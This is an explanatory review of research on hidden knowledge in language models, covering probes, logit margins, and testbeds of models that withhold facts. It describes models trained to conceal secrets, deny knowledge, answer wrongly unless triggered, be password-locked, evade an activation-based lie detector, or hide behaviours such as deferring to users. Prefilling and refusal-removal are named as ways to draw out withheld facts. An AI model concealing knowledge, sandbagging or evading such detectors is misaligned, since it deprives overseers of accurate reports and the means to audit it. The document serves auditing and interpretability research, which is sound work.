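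Even a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. In the experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe was first trained on examples from a context where the truth completely determined the answer the model was supposed to give. The probe couldn't learn whether to track the truth or the expected answer, and testing it on more examples of the same kind didn't reveal the problem. A new probe, trained on labelled examples from contexts where the two differed, recovered the truth with an AUC of 1.000. The remedy is to test probes on something like a contrast set, where the truth and the other things a probe might track give different answers. For the Oasis fact, that would include negated statements and true statements that most people would reject.

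A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can forecast accurately by reversing every tip, but the forecasts don't represent what the uncle believes, and the uncle doesn't invest by them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later set four standards for calling something in a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model itself. The CCS loss checks only one part of coherence, that a statement and its opposite can't both be true.

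## What probes show about hidden knowledge

A probe reads a model's activations, so it might find the name of the Boardwalk there even when the model never writes it. Unsupervised probes can pick up almost any prominent feature, so studies of hidden knowledge usually train their probes on answers already marked right or wrong. They then compare the probe with the model's own outputs. If the probe is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, the difference measures hidden knowledge.

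### Comparing answers to the same question

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, then trained linear probes to predict from the hidden states whether each answer was right. The probes worked best at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at that point had an AUC of 0.85 for the chat version of Mistral 7B, while the best score based on token probabilities had 0.75. For Llama 3 8B the figures were closer, at 0.83 and 0.79.

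Orgad and colleagues also report that a model may encode the right answer yet consistently give a wrong one. But their probes transferred poorly between different kinds of task. A probe that read Mistral's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had answered, had an AUC of 0.76, so it must have been detecting something like the question's difficulty. A probe can detect that a model is uncertain without showing that the model encodes the right answer.

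Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, deal with this problem by comparing different answers to the same question. They collect right and wrong answers, give each one a score S, and count how often a right answer outscores a wrong one:

K = (pairs in which S(right) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

For a given fact, K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The scores can come from the model's outputs or from a probe. The model has hidden knowledge if its average K over many facts is clearly higher with the probe than with any score based on outputs.

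One example question for Gemma 2 9B is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers are right and four are wrong, so there are eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of rating it correct | Probe's score |
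|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

In the third column, "Volvo" outscores every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" outscores none, so a correct answer scores higher in three of the eight pairs. Adjusting the probabilities for answer length lowers K to 0.25. The fourth column comes from showing Gemma each candidate and asking whether it is correct. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" there, and a tie doesn't count.

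The probe ranks the six candidates in the right order, but its scores are low. It gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, barely more than "BMW Group", and a 50% cutoff would reject all six. K depends only on the order, so a perfect K doesn't mean that the activations identify the answer with any confidence.

### The gap in three models

The full experiment used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions for each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because they are hard to guess and have one clear answer. Each model gave its most probable answer and then 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. Another model graded all the answers, and the researchers added the reference answer if the tested model hadn't generated it.

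They trained the probe on a separate set of questions, mostly ones the model could answer. For each question, they gave the probe the model's correct answer and a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature. If the training set had mixed questions the model could answer with ones it couldn't, the probe might have learned to distinguish those two kinds of question instead of correct and wrong answers.

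The probe had a higher average K than any of the three output scores for every model and every type of question. Its advantage over the best output score averaged 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. If the best output score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% advantage would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly.

The best output score was always the model's own rating of a candidate. Llama's gap is small because the model was fairly good at rating answers, including some it rarely wrote. Rating a candidate is closer to recognition than to recall, and so is probing, since the probe reads the hidden state after the candidate is already in the text. A high K is therefore evidence that the weights hold some information about the fact, but it doesn't show that the model could produce the name.

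### Right answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates for these questions, the probe ranked it first about one time in six, or for 9% of all questions. Counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1% lowers the 9% to 7.2%.

Chance can't easily explain this. The marriage questions averaged roughly 220 different answers each, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 1% of the time. A single marking error can make a perfect ranking look imperfect, or the reverse, but the researchers checked 1,080 marks by hand and estimated the marker's overall accuracy at more than 99%.

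The table shows what hidden knowledge of this kind could be worth in practice. The figures are averages for the three models.

| How the final answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
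| A perfect judge picks from the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing by probe score adds only 2.5 points to ordinary answering, but would add nearly 11 if the right answer were always among the choices. The last row shows that the samples included a right answer for 44.3% of questions, but the probe picked one for only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers it missed were lucky guesses. So sampling can produce right answers even when the probe gives no sign that the model knows them. The probe can also favour answers that sampling never produces.

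"Never" here means never in 1,000 samples from one prompt. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in that many samples, so an answer that never appeared probably had a lower probability than that under the prompt used. K is supposed to be an average over all paraphrases of a question, but the researchers used a single wording to save computing time. They also told the models to reply with the name alone, which left no room for thinking. Calderon and colleagues found that models often produce a fact after thinking or in a different context when they can't produce it directly, so some of the missing 9% might have appeared that way.

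### A model that answers YES to everything

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of what probes find can be read from the model's output scores without a probe. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest each differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

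The researchers then looked at the logit margin, the raw score for YES minus the raw score for NO:

m = u_YES − u_NO

If the model has to choose between the two words, it picks YES whenever the margin m is above zero. In an invented example, three valid conclusions have margins of 3.8, 3.3 and 2.7, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.0, 2.4 and 2.0. Every margin is positive, so the model always answers YES. Yet in eight of the nine pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one has the higher margin, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With a cutoff of 2.5 instead of zero, the model would get five of the six right.

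Qwen's real margins had an AUC of 0.887, but their average was 4.6 standard deviations above the cutoff. For each of the 30 logical structures in their test, Villuri and colleagues chose a new cutoff using the other 29. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cutoff worked just as well and needed no marked answers, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

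A linear probe on the hidden states reached 0.964. Villuri and colleagues use the comparison between the margin and the probe to separate three explanations for a model whose answers look like chance:

| Explanation | AUC of the logit margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different cutoff |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
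| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing, as far as a linear probe can tell |

Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated. The probe's extra 0.077 is the concealed part, and it nearly disappears in larger models from the same family:

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice of YES or NO only | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
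| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with the cutoff adjusted | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model looks worse than the middle one in free answers only because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Counting these replies as errors would suggest a loss of knowledge that the logit margin doesn't show.

### How wording moves the cutoff

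Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer words and two orders for the options, making 120 combinations. In the 90 that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved further from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was close to chance, however well the margin ranked the conclusions. The ranking changed less across prompts than accuracy did, and the spread in each model's margin AUC was between an eighth and a half of the spread in its accuracy.

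In this experiment, when rewording a yes-or-no question improved the answer, the new wording had usually just moved the margins relative to the cutoff. A user who gets a better answer this way could easily conclude instead that the new wording reached knowledge the old one had missed.

Worked examples had much the same effect. When the researchers put four solved problems before each question, the smallest model's average margin fell almost exactly to zero and its accuracy rose to about 81%. The margin's AUC hardly changed, rising from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any change of cutoff did, so the extra text probably did contribute something new.

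The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. The margin ranked almost every pair of valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round, which moving the cutoff can't correct. This means the model could distinguish valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letter to each.

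### What the logic test says about stored facts

The premises were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall anything. The problems were synthetic and in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. A shifted cutoff can explain why a model wrongly agrees that Oasis first played at the Haçienda, but not why it fails to name the Boardwalk when asked an open question, because the name then has to be more probable than every other token, not just NO.

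Nor can a shifted cutoff explain the results of *Inside-Out*. When those researchers had a model rate a candidate answer, they used only its scores for two letters, A for correct and B for incorrect:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

This probability rises whenever the margin u_A − u_B rises, so both rank candidates in the same order. K depends only on that order, so moving the cutoff doesn't change it. *Inside-Out* therefore already compares its probe with a logit margin, and still finds a gap.

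The choice of letters could matter, however, because Villuri and colleagues got their strangest results with arbitrary symbols. A rating prompt that used YES and NO might have ranked the candidates better. Hidden knowledge must by definition exceed *every* score based on outputs, but the experiment tried only three. The 40% gap might shrink with a better prompt or grow with a better probe.

Whether most of the signal reaches the logits also depends on the task. Villuri and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B on a second problem, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to check the ant's final position. Every false position was the correct answer to another problem, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was false. After four to six moves, the logit margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests there was little signal to find. After two or three moves, the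 figures were 0.59 and 0.70. More than half of the signal the probe found in these shorter problems was missing from the logit margin, a much larger share than in the logic test.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is also a small model in its own right, and it may learn a task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which each word had a random label. "Dog" might always be label 12 and "run" always label 40. The labels mean nothing, so the probe has to memorise them. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives the probe's selectivity:

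selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the second can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. This is one reason most studies of hidden knowledge use linear probes.

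Random labels aren't a perfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe did well on random labels even though other tests suggested the probe was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come entirely from the probe. The hidden state contains the identity of the word, and a random label is a function of that identity.

Researchers can also design a control that preserves the pattern they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real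 probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Clues in the answer and the question

Sometimes the visible text is enough to predict whether an answer is right. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, and compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe had an AUC of 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without seeing the activations.

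Their logic test has a milder form of the same problem. With the premises removed, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions were implausible on their own. With the premises included, the AUC was 0.962. When the altered conclusion used the same words with the roles exchanged, the AUC fell to 0.592 without the premises but only to 0.915 with them, so the activations carried some information about whether the conclusion followed.

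*Inside-Out* asks for names, which avoids obvious fragments, but its candidate answers could still differ in form. The right answers in the probe's training set exactly matched the reference, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which produces odd answers. A probe could learn to score names higher when they have the tidy form used in a reference database. That might help it pick out a reference answer that the researchers had added to a list of the model's own samples. One could check this by adding to the list the reference answer from a different question of the same kind, such as the name of somebody else's husband, and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

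The question itself can also contain clues to whether a model will answer correctly. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used probes on three small models' hidden states, taken just before they answered, to predict whether the answer would be right. He compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to the hidden state. One used only the words of the question, and the other three used features such as its length and any year it mentioned. Two of those three also used the subject area, and one of those two also used the question's intended difficulty.

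On Kazei's own set of 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers, which is within the normal variation between test runs. The results on two established question sets, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Probe's advantage on PopQA | Probe's advantage on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
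| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the difference comes from a stage of Llama's training that taught it to decline questions it tended to get wrong. Most of Llama's advantage remained when he left out the questions it had declined, so the probe wasn't just predicting refusals.

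Clues in the question can't raise K, because K compares candidate answers to the same question. But they can make a single accuracy figure misleading when a probe is trained on many questions. For example, a probe that predicts whether a model will correctly name a band's first venue may have learned that questions about famous bands are easier.

### Recall without truth

A wrong answer can also come from something the model has stored, as when it names King Tut's as the venue of Oasis's debut. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has stored a strong association between Obama and the city, but wrongly uses it to answer a question about his birthplace.

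Cheang and colleagues collected 12,293 answers each from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it depended on what the model had stored about the subject. They called the rest unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

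The researchers then tested how well different scores could separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUCs for Llama:

| Score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

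Every score works well on unassociated errors and much less well on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, and are a much weaker sign of whether the result is true. Training the models to decline questions gave a similar result. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors, compared with only 33% when it was trained and tested on associated errors.

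Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined associated errors by their resemblance to correct answers on one internal measure, so a resemblance on other internal measures is unsurprising. They acknowledge this for the attention results, but point out that separate interventions on the subject's hidden state gave the same pattern. An AUC of 0.69 is also well above chance, so some information about truth remains.

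Associated errors were most common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular group and 1% about the least popular. A probe may therefore be least reliable for a subject like Oasis, where a model could confuse several real venues. *Inside-Out* partly accounts for this, because its wrong candidates come from the model's own answers and include plausible ones such as "BMW". A probe test that used randomly chosen clubs as wrong answers could show only that the model associates the Boardwalk with Oasis.

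### Information the model may not use

Even with good controls, a probe may find information that the model never uses. Villuri and colleagues trace this warning to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), and they describe their own probes as correlational. To find out whether a model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state along the direction that predicted correct answers and found no consistent effect. Pushing in opposite directions had similar effects, and the few answers that changed were mostly for the same borderline questions. This is weak evidence about hidden knowledge in general, because Qwen's probe had barely outperformed classifiers that read only the question. Testing Llama, whose probe did much better, would be more informative.

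A strong push along the direction that predicted refusals changed how Qwen began its replies. All 30 replies to questions it had got wrong now opened with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% of them went on to decline, and the rest continued to an answer. After the same push, about half the answers to questions it had originally got right were still correct, so a changed opening did not always stop Qwen from giving the correct fact.

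Pushing the other way made the model attempt questions it had previously declined. With the strongest push, 77% of its replies to these questions were wrong and 17% were still refusals. The model doesn't seem to have known many of the answers it withheld, but this test was unlikely to show otherwise. All of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events that the benchmark classed as later than its training data, so in most cases there was probably no stored fact to recover.

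## Testing elicitation on models known to withhold facts

If a method for bringing out hidden knowledge fails to get the venue of Oasis's first gig from a model, the method may have failed or the model may never have stored the venue. If the method produces "the Boardwalk", the model may have stored the name or guessed it. So it makes sense to try a method first on a model that is known to hold a particular fact and keep it out of its answers. The success rate on that model shows how often the method brings out a stored fact. Running the method on a similar model without the fact shows how often it produces the fact anyway.

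### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early set of such models to experiment on eliciting latent knowledge, and described them in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. In the addition set, for example, the models learn to accept sums whose first digit is one too high when the prompt mentions Bob.

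The researchers trained linear probes on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob. In the hardest version, the probes trained only on Alice's easy questions and had to pick out the right answers to Bob's hard ones. The score is the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUC − AUC_floor) / (AUC_ceiling − AUC_floor)

The floor of 0.53 comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 from one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, had an AUC of 0.79 and recovered about three-quarters of the gap between the two. It recovered 89% when difficulty didn't change between training and testing. CCS, the unsupervised method, recovered 54% after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% after training on all the questions, the way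 an unsupervised method is meant to be used.

Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output instead of the truth. Results also depended on how the questions were worded. When the questions to Mistral 7B came in many different templates, the best supervised probe fell from 87% to 83%, and CCS fell from 67% to about zero.

Most of the 12 datasets reveal little about stored facts, because the prompt contains the sum, review or passage that the model needs. Four do depend on stored facts: which cities are capitals, which are in the Northern Hemisphere, which have more than 30,000 people, and who wrote which book. Training barely produced the intended mistakes about capitals and authors, so there was almost no gap to recover. Mallen and colleagues left out the population dataset because its easy questions all had the same answer. On the remaining dataset, hemispheres, the best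 probe recovered 92% of the gap. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of fact and a question with two possible answers.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In the testbed built by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, models use a piece of information but deny having it. The researchers trained three kinds:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word appears nowhere in its training examples, so the model has to work it out from the hints.
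- One follows an instruction that arrives in coded form in the prompt, and won't reveal what the instruction was.
- One gives advice that fits a user of one gender but says it doesn't know the user's gender.

Only the first and third hold their secret in the weights. The second reads it from the prompt each time.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was given one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus whatever an elicitation method had produced, and then guessed the secret. The exchange was either an ordinary request, such as one for a hint or health advice, or a direct attempt to make the model reveal its secret. The auditor had one guess at the word or the gender, and the score is the percentage it got right. It had five guesses at the instruction. GPT-4 rated each out of 100 for how close it was in meaning to the real instruction, and the score is the highest rating.

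| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchange | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary exchange, plus the best reading of activations | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Direct exchange | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Direct exchange, plus the best reading of activations | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Direct exchange, plus the best prefilling method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

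Prefilling methods write the opening of a turn and have the model continue it. They worked much better than the other methods for eliciting the instruction and the gender. For the secret word, no method worked well after a direct question, partly because training had strongly suppressed that word. Adding random noise to the activations, raising the temperature and filling the prompt with examples of other secrets being revealed each helped only slightly.

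The methods that read activations list the words or concepts most active inside the model. They doubled the auditor's success at finding the secret word when the model gave hints, but were almost useless when it refused. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without representing the word in its activations. Whether a fact stored in the weights also appears in the activations therefore depends partly on the question.

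As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, which had no secret. The auditor then guessed the word 9–30% of the time, worse than its 42% from the hints alone. So the gains came from the secret and not from giving the auditor more to read. The table still somewhat overstates how well these methods work, since each column shows only the best of four readings. For the user's gender, the other three raised the auditor's score after a direct question to only 58–66%, and an auditor with no answer key wouldn't know which of the four to trust.

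How the secret got into the model also affected the results. In an earlier draft, the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations, and the secret left such strong traces in the activations that reading the activations looked unrealistically effective. The researchers also concede that a longer conversation might reveal these secrets without any special method.

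### Models that censor real events

Some models already withhold facts, so researchers don't have to train them to do it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used open models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, which is evidence that they hold the facts.

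The test has 90 questions on 12 subjects. To make an answer key, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times, split the answers into single facts, and kept those that came up at least three times and passed a check by another model. The key has more than 1,500 reference facts. Each censored model answered every question ten times, and a grader marked each reference fact as mentioned, contradicted or absent in each answer. A fact counts as mentioned overall if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

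The table gives the percentages for plain questions and for the method that drew out the most facts from each model. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of addressed facts that the model contradicted.

| Model and method | Mentioned | Contradicted | Absent | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, plain question | 68.8 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, examples in the prompt | 85.9 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9% |
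| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain question | 26.5 | 43.8 | 29.8 | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuning for honesty | 73.2 | 20.2 | 6.6 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain question | 26.1 | 24.8 | 49.1 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1, examples in the prompt | 92.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, plain question | 41.3 | 30.8 | 27.9 | 43% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, text completion outside the chat format | 91.7 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, plain question | 39.5 | 32.2 | 28.3 | 45% |
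| Qwen3.5-397B, text completion outside the chat format | 80.5 | 7.2 | 12.2 | 8% |

The extra facts must have come from the weights, because neither the examples nor the fine-tuning data concerned the censored subjects. But no method eliminated all the false claims, and the table undercounts them because it omits any that don't contradict a reference fact.

Getting a model to say more can also make it say more false things. Editing the weights of Qwen3-VL-8B to remove refusals cut its refusal rate from 17.6% to 0.6%. A typical answer then mentioned 24.5% of the facts instead of 14.1%, but the share of answers with at least one contradiction rose from 45% to 58%. Counting only the true facts released would not reveal this rise in contradictions.

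Some of the successful methods may work by disrupting the censorship without making the model more honest. Even filling the prompt with random chat conversations made answers noticeably more honest, and the researchers attribute most of the gain from truthful examples to this effect. Fine-tuning on instructions unrelated to honesty also helped, but not when the answers to the same instructions came from a Chinese model.

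The methods ranked differently than they had for secret-keeping models. Prefilling the user's turn worked best on the secret-keeping models, but in this study it did worse than plain questions for both of the smaller Qwen models. Adding examples to the prompt helped little with the secret-keeping models but was among the best methods here. The two studies used different kinds of examples, so the comparison for that method is rougher.

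This testbed is more realistic than one with implanted secrets, but the researchers have less control over it. They know the reference facts are true but can't be sure that each model stored all of them. If no method elicits a fact, the model may still be withholding it or may never have learned it.

The censored models were also good at recognising their own false answers. Qwen3-32B was right 86% of the time when it judged an answer presented as another model's, after adjusting for the numbers of true and false answers. GPT-4.1 mini scored 92%. When the models were asked directly whether their last response had been inaccurate, Qwen3-32B scored 75% and the smaller Qwen model scored 34%, well below chance.

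### Reading which answer a model recognises

Police examiners sometimes test whether a suspect recognises a detail of a crime by showing it among plausible alternatives and measuring the suspect's response to each. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, does something similar with a model's activations. The method shows the model a multiple-choice question and saves the hidden state at the last token of each option. From questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, it calculates a direction:

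w = average of (right option's state − mean of the wrong options' states)

Each option in a new question gets a score for how far its hidden state points along w, and the highest-scoring option is taken to be the one the model recognises. Suppose the scores for Oasis's first venue are 1.9 for the Boardwalk, 0.6 for the Haçienda, 0.4 for the International and 0.2 for King Tut's (invented numbers). If the model answers "the Haçienda", its answer scores 1.3 below the top option, which is a sign that it may be withholding what it knows.

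Dingeto first instructed eight models to answer against what they knew. The method picked the right option 70–87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it did so 28–40% of the time, where chance is 25%. Further tests used models altered by training:

| Model | Right option recognised | Same test on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 85% | 30% |
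| Locked with a password, by other researchers | 93% | About 30% |
| Blocked by "circuit-breaking", by other researchers | 90% | About 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning | 39%, down from 85% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after unlearning, two methods | 36% and 38%, down from 85% | 35% |
| Trained to evade this method | 34% | 31% |

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Dingeto interprets the results as showing that the method distinguishes facts a model withholds from facts it no longer has. This is reasonable if it refers only to knowledge that prompts can draw out. But other researchers have restored some unlearned knowledge with light fine-tuning, so a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights. The method also can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

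Several controls support the claim that Dingeto's method uses more than the model's output. When a question has only two options, a probe can find the right answer by detecting which option the model falsely gives and picking the other. One such probe scored 98.5%, but fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on dishonest ones. Dingeto's method still worked under those conditions. A classifier given only the text of the options picked the right one 30% of the time, compared with 82% for the method. Adding the direction w to the hidden state of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Gemma seems to use this information, though only to a modest extent in this experiment.

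Telling a hidden answer from an unknown one was harder. For the model trained to answer wrongly without a trigger, the detector that used activations had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for one that used only outward behaviour. For the password-locked and circuit-broken models, outward behaviour worked about as well as activations, because these models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. This step also requires an earlier copy of the model. For trivia questions without options, the researcher had to build a list of candidate answers from the model's own samples. The method found the hidden answer 74% of the time, but using only the text of the candidates found it 68% of the time.

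The method and several stronger probes failed on the model in the last row of the table, yet that model still answered 71% of questions correctly when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger it answered only 11% correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must still have been using the right answer to avoid it.

### Whether direct, narrow questions were enough

When models were trained to keep a secret, a direct question revealed less than an indirect request for a hint, even though the question was narrower. The auditor found the secret word 1% of the time with the direct question and 42% of the time with the request for a hint. But the researchers had trained the models to refuse direct questions about the secret, so the result is weak evidence of how such questions would work on a model without that training. The same limit applies to the quirky models and to most of Dingeto's,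 which were made to give wrong answers to specific questions.

The censored models are a fairer test because their developers decided what to suppress. Some of the 90 questions are quite narrow, such as when the founder of Falun Gong left China and where he settled. They are in the test because Qwen3-32B tended to answer them falsely. Casademunt and colleagues began with equal numbers of broad and targeted questions, but the averages above combine the two, so they can't show which kind drew out more information.

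Asking again helped. One plain answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the reference facts on average, and ten answers together mentioned 69%. A user could get most of the facts by asking repeatedly, but the answers would still be false on balance for about a quarter of the facts the model addressed. Ten plain answers from DeepSeek-R1 yielded only 26%.

### Withheld facts and forgotten facts

A model that withholds a fact can usually produce it in some ordinary circumstances, such as when the trigger appears or the censorship fails. Training has added an obstacle that keeps the fact out of other answers, and removing or avoiding it may be enough to elicit the fact. A model that fails to recall a fact may have no such obstacle. The question may just not lead to the fact, as when a model has learned that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk but can't name the band when given the name of the club.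 Editing out refusals probably wouldn't help in that case.

Thinking may help models recall facts but do little to stop them from withholding facts. In WikiProfile, it recovered many of the facts that models had encoded but didn't recall directly. In the censorship test, switching it on raised Qwen3-32B's yield over ten answers from 69% to 74%, a difference not much larger than the margin of error, and left the accuracy of single answers about the same. This comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different models and questions.

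Reading activations may not transfer either. Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly when it isn't hiding anything. If a model can't recall the Boardwalk but can pick it from a list, the method might detect that knowledge, but so would an ordinary multiple-choice question. If the model can't pick it from the list, the question counts as unknown, and on unknown questions the method performs only a little above chance. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on invented biographies are a more direct reason for doubt. Their simplest model had stored people's employers, but a probe could almost never find the employer from the person's name.

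A method that works on one model that withholds information may not work on another. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it when asked. Auditing worked better on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than on those that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder. The study tested behaviours rather than facts, but if eliciting facts also depends on how a model was trained, that would explain why prefilling the user's turn worked so well on implanted secrets and so badly on censorship.

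Multiple-choice scores can help to distinguish withholding from forgetting. A model that deliberately avoids the right option will choose it less often than chance, as the model trained to evade Dingeto's method did. A model that has forgotten the answer should score at about chance, unless something draws it towards a particular wrong answer, such as the more famous Haçienda. Testing whether a method can recover forgotten facts would require models known to have forgotten them, such as those trained on the invented biographies, or facts that a model can complete in a passage but can't give in answer to a question.

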